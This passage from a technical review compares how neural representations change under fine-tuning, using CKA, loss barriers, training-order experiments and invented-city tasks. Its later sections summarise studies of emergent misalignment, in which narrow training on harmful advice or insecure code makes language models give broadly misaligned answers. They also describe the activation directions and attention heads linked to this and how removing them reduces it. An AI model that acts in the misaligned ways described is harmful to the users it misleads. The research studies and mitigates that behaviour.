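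Some of the decline may also come from the fixed dictionary, which may fit the fine-tuned model's activations less well than the ones it was trained on. A useful control would move the original activations the same distance in random directions and measure how many features change. If the similarity fell just as far, the drop to 0.557 would mostly reflect the measure's sensitivity.

Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. In layer 22, features for program code made up 40% of the disturbed features he classified after training on logical inference (four of ten) and 25% after training on mathematics (five of twenty). These samples are small because he classified only the ten most disturbed features for each unusual direction of change. The same limitation affects his finding that safety training mostly disturbs early layers. He counted 30 features in layer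 7 and 10 in layer 22 because he examined three directions in layer 7 and only one in layer 22.

### Good performance at low similarity

In *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation*, by Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), fine-tuned models moved much further from their starting points. The researchers fine-tuned three vision Transformers on five collections of medical images. Before that, one model had learned to classify everyday photographs, OpenCLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2 had learned from images without labels.

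Three pretrained models (a classifier, OpenCLIP and DINOv2) were each fine-tuned 20 times on photographs of skin lesions. After fine-tuning, CKA with the pretrained model was generally below 0.4 for the classifier and OpenCLIP, and below 0.45 for DINOv2. Pretraining still helped on images of the retina, where the fine-tuned classifier reached an accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 72.7% for the same architecture trained from scratch. On chest images, however, two of the three fine-tuned models scored slightly below the one trained from scratch.

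These low CKA values do not establish that fine-tuning erased information the models had learned. The skin images have seven classes, so the labels can constrain at most six directions of the embedding. If fine-tuning greatly stretched those directions, CKA would fall even if all the old information remained, as in the rectangle example. Zu and colleagues tested how much information remained by classifying everyday photographs according to their nearest neighbours in the fine-tuned representation. After training on skin lesions, accuracy was 71.7% for the classifier, 23.4% for OpenCLIP and 5.9% for DINOv2. Stretching can also change which points are neighbours, so a linear readout would be a better test of whether the information is gone.

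Some OpenCLIP runs were both accurate and comparatively similar to the pretrained model. Good performance therefore did not require a large change, and the medical data alone did not determine how much a model changed. The training settings probably had a strong influence, since all the models used the same fairly high learning rate.

That may also help explain the contrast with OLMo2-32B, along with its far greater size and more varied fine-tuning data. The broad arrangement of inputs in the early and middle layers survives fine-tuning most reliably, at least in language models that continue to work with text. The late layers and individual features are less stable, and narrow data can shift the average activation even on texts unrelated to the training topic. Mixing in varied data often reduces that shift, but there is much less evidence that it protects individual features, because Chopra's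 experiments did not include mixing.

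## Whether separately fine-tuned models stay alike

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually resemble each other, but they may have inherited most of the resemblance. Linear CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables of inner products. If each fine-tuned model has a CKA of 0.98 with the pretrained model, each is about 11.5 degrees away from it. The two are then at most 23 degrees apart, so their CKA with each other is at least 0.92, even if one was fine-tuned on medicine and the other on chess. Subtracting the pretrained model's activations from each model's before computing CKA leaves only the changes to compare.

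Separately pretrained models have no common activations to subtract, and each model's change is a vector in its own coordinates. They may also respond differently to the same data, even if a linear map relates their representations exactly. In the earlier baking example, a constant b and a topic-specific number c shared the change that fine-tuning required. Suppose one model marks baking texts with an activation of 1 and another with an activation of √10, and the second model's later weights compensate for the difference. Gradient descent then changes the topic-specific part of the second model's score ten times as fast as b. Fine-tuning ends with b = 2 in the first model and b = 0.36 in the second, so the two now score baking words differently in a text about football. The linear identifiability theorems count representations that differ only in scale as equivalent, even though such differences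 can change the result of fine-tuning.

### New cities on a trained map

Park took the model that had learned all seven city tasks and fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Each fine-tuning set contained 100,000 questions from one task, each involving at least one new city. It also contained 20,000 rows of the original data, to prevent forgetting, and 256 rows from each task without new cities. A model that stored the new cities on its existing map should also have been able to use them in the other six tasks.

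Improvement was scored on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on the new cities before fine-tuning and 1 is its usual performance on real cities. For numerical answers,

score = log(E_before / E_after) / log(E_before / E_real),

where E is the average error. If the error falls from 1,000 to 100, and the error for real cities is 10, the score is 0.5.

Fine-tuning on angles substantially improved performance on all the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, the model could use the new cities only for distances. The distances from a new city to three known cities that are not in a line determine its position, so a lack of information can't explain this failure.

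Park hypothesizes that gradient descent on the distance task stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use. A simplified example shows how this could happen despite joint pretraining. Suppose the model stores the position x of every real city in two coordinates, m and e. The other tasks use m, while the distance task uses m + 3e. Pretraining on all the tasks gives m = e = x for real cities.

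A new city starts with m = e = 0. Fine-tuning on distances requires only that m + 3e = 4x, and gradient descent changes e three times as fast as m, so it stops at m = 0.4x and e = 1.2x. The distances are correct, but on the other tasks the model places the city at 40% of its true coordinate. Joint pretraining made the two coordinates equal for the cities it covered, but it did not create a mechanism that keeps them equal for new ones.

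Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks, with 100,000 questions per task, and averaged the results over four random seeds. The expected score on each task was the higher of the two scores from fine-tuning on either task alone. Pairs that included distance consistently scored lower than expected. Adding correct distance questions therefore made the model less able to use the new cities in other tasks, even though they did not replace any questions from those tasks. The mechanism behind this harm is unknown. The example with m and e does not explain it, because a second task that used m would force both coordinates to the right value.

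The internal measurements match the scores. Park fitted a linear readout of the coordinates on 4,000 real cities and applied it to the invented ones. The errors were nearly ten times as large after fine-tuning with distance as without it. When the invented cities were included in pretraining, the readout located them as accurately as real cities, so their position in the ocean did not cause the larger errors. A model with about four times as many parameters also did worse when the pair included distance.

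The CKA between models trained from scratch on single tasks partly predicted these results. If a model trained only on task X and a model trained only on task Y had similar representations, fine-tuning the seven-task model on X tended to help more with Y. Park calls tasks with low single-task CKA "divergent". But distance was the only clearly divergent task, so the correlation may depend heavily on it. Park also stresses that the correlation does not establish that raising a task's CKA would improve fine-tuning.

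### How far small disturbances separate two runs

Park's models learned different things during fine-tuning, but models trained on the same data can also diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a difference is enough to cause this. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, with all other sources of randomness fixed, so the copies would have stayed identical without the change.

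Their main measure is the loss barrier between the final weights θ and θ′:

barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)],

where ℓ is the training loss and α runs from 0 to 1. A barrier near zero means that the loss stays low along the straight line between the two networks. A high barrier means that they lie in separate low-loss regions.

For a small image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a high barrier between the two copies. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier. Reordering the neurons to align the two networks did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably not learned the same solution with their neurons in a different order. Pairs with higher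 barriers also had less similar representations, measured by CKA.

Pretrained networks withstood far larger disturbances. In image classifiers, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable, and moving from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to CIFAR-10, which has 10, was more stable than the reverse. The CIFAR result fits the idea that varied pretraining helps, but the fine-tuning task also differed, and ten classes may be easier to learn than 100.

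Language models did not follow this trend. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT that had received 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE, which test whether one text answers or implies another, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. It was also the most accurate on both tasks after fine-tuning, reaching 91% on QNLI, compared with 84% for the version with the least pretraining. More pretraining can thus improve performance while making runs less repeatable. OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, also became less stable in some cases when it had more pretraining before learning to solve mathematics problems.

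Kwok and colleagues suggest that the most heavily pretrained models may have overfitted their pretraining data. BERT went through its text about 100 times, so most of the additional steps added no new contexts. The length of pretraining is therefore a poor substitute for diversity, and the result is not evidence against diversity. The fine-tuning results are averages of only two runs. Barriers measure whether the weights are compatible, so two networks separated by a barrier could still have representations that differ only by a linear map.

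### Reversing the order of training

Reversing the order of two training phases is a larger disturbance. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then went through the same final phase, which covered all ten digits.

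The remaining difference is defined as

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂) / 2,

where the two CKA values compare the networks at the second convolutional layer and at the fully connected layer just before the output. If H is zero, CKA finds no difference at either layer.

In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, the mean H was 0.139, and the networks gave different answers for about 3% of test images. After 10,000 steps of common training, H was 0.153 across all 20 pairs. In a longer experiment with five pairs, H was 0.190 after 50,000 steps, so more common training did not remove the difference. When the first two phases contained all ten digits but differed in whether the images were upright or rotated, H was 0.162 once the accuracies matched.

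An H of 0.139 corresponds to an average CKA of about 0.86, the same as in the earlier example where one model doubled one of the two map coordinates. Much of the difference could therefore be stretching, which a linear map would undo. Consistent with this, new linear readouts from the two networks with 500 labelled examples per digit differed in accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points on average. CCA would be a more direct test, since two representations can support equally accurate readouts of the digit and still differ in other information.

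The order of the phases may also matter less than it appears to, because a tiny early disturbance can easily separate two runs. A useful control would be pairs that learned the phases in the same order but with different batches. If their H were also about 0.15, the difference would reflect general instability rather than a lasting effect of the order. The readouts offer modest evidence that order does have an effect. With 50 examples per digit, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were more accurate by 0.58 percentage points on average, whereas random separation should favour neither order.

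### Different narrow data, similar changes

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour after narrow training, however, provides evidence that separately fine-tuned models can stay alike. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models. For each version, they subtracted the average activations during acceptable answers from the average during misaligned ones. The resulting directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 across training datasets, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Removing one version's direction from another version also reduced the second version's bad behaviour.

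Part of this similarity may come from the original model, because two fine-tuned versions of it process text in much the same way. If both give similar kinds of bad answers, the difference between how each represents bad and good answers could point in a similar direction even if fine-tuning had barely changed those representations.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reduced this problem by comparing how each model had changed from the original. Three versions of Qwen2.5-14B had been fine-tuned, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The changes in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of a matching kind.

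The agreement apparently comes from something already present in the original model. Nadaf gave that model the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and used the differences in its activations to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing as many random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have removed its ability to adopt a bad character at all. All these results come from one original model.

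The similarity extends to particular attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ranked 368 heads in each of three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on the same kinds of advice. They ranked the heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations toward the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

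They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir transferred them from one version to another, the transferred outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on the preference for misaligned answers. This test and the replacement test used only nine prompts. The rankings may also reflect which heads could already strongly influence the answer in the original model, which would be another inherited similarity.

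### When the shared direction disappears

The three kinds of advice differ in subject but share a format, in which a person asks for help and receives a harmful answer. Li and colleagues included training data made up of program code and found much less agreement between models with the same starting point.

| Original model | Training data of the two versions | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
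| Olmo | Medical advice / financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice / insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice / insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice / unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice / medical advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice / aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The low values show that a common starting point does not guarantee a common direction. The difference between the directions also affected behaviour. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

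These results do not necessarily contradict Nadaf's. Nadaf found directions in the original model for domains including code, but the similarity of 0.90 concerned only three versions trained on advice. An original model can represent recklessness similarly in medicine and code even if training on code mainly changes something else.

Li and colleagues also found that the original model's representation helps predict where bad behaviour will spread. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in that representation. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, and both choices tend to strengthen the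 correlation.

If this relation holds generally, separately pretrained models that represent the same prompts as similar should also misbehave on similar prompts after the same fine-tuning. The convergence of nearest neighbours would then matter in practice, even if the distances did not match exactly. Li and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### The same fine-tuning on separately pretrained models

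In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different developers on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3 families and had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Syed then counted how many answers to 115 test prompts, most of them unrelated to programming, contained code or referred to insecure programming. Before fine-tuning, each model produced four such answers. After fine-tuning, Qwen produced 76, Gemma 43, Llama 72 and Ministral 50.

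For each model, Syed subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's to get a direction. Removing each direction from the fine-tuned model it came from reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51. Removing random directions of the same length had almost no effect in three of the four models, and in Gemma the effect depended on the random seed.

Syed fitted linear maps between the models' activations and used them to translate each direction into the other three models' coordinates. Six of the 12 translated directions reduced the behaviour when removed, by 13 to 46 answers. But for all six, a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect of the translated one, so the reductions are not good evidence that the models had changed in the same way. The translated vectors may have been so long that removing almost any vector of that length would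 have disrupted the model.

The maps may also be unreliable, because they relate spaces with more than a thousand coordinates and the evaluation set contained only 115 prompts. Zhou and colleagues used about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences to fit their maps between language models. A translation in Syed's experiment could therefore fail because the map is poor, even if the models changed in similar ways. The measure of behaviour is also narrow, since a model can insert code into an answer without being harmful.

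### The missing before-and-after comparison

Syed applied the same narrow fine-tuning to separately pretrained models but did not report how closely their representations matched before and after. The models also differed in architecture, size and pretraining data, so any change in agreement would have several possible causes. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned two separately pretrained BERT models of the same design, but compared each run with its own disturbed copy, not with the other model.

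Researchers could test this directly by taking two such models and fitting a linear map A from the first model's activations to the second's on a large, varied set of texts. They would then fine-tune both models on the same narrow data and measure their CCA again, once on texts about the training topic and once on unrelated texts. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the average changes in the two models' activations, the cosine between δ₁A and δ₂ would measure how closely the directions of those changes correspond.

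Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights, with different batch orders, would show how high these scores can realistically go. Random changes of the same size, translated with the same map, would give the chance level. Fine-tuning another pair of models on an equal amount of varied text would separate the effect of narrow data from the effect of additional training.

Testing the role of diversity would also require changing the pretraining data. Some pairs of models would train on a corpus about many subjects and others on an equally large corpus about a few, and then all of them would receive the same narrow fine-tuning. If varied pretraining constrains how models adapt as well as what they initially represent, the pairs with varied pretraining should remain more alike. Park's results with new cities give reason to doubt that this will always happen, because a model can use one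 map for everything it learned in pretraining and still fail to put new information on it.
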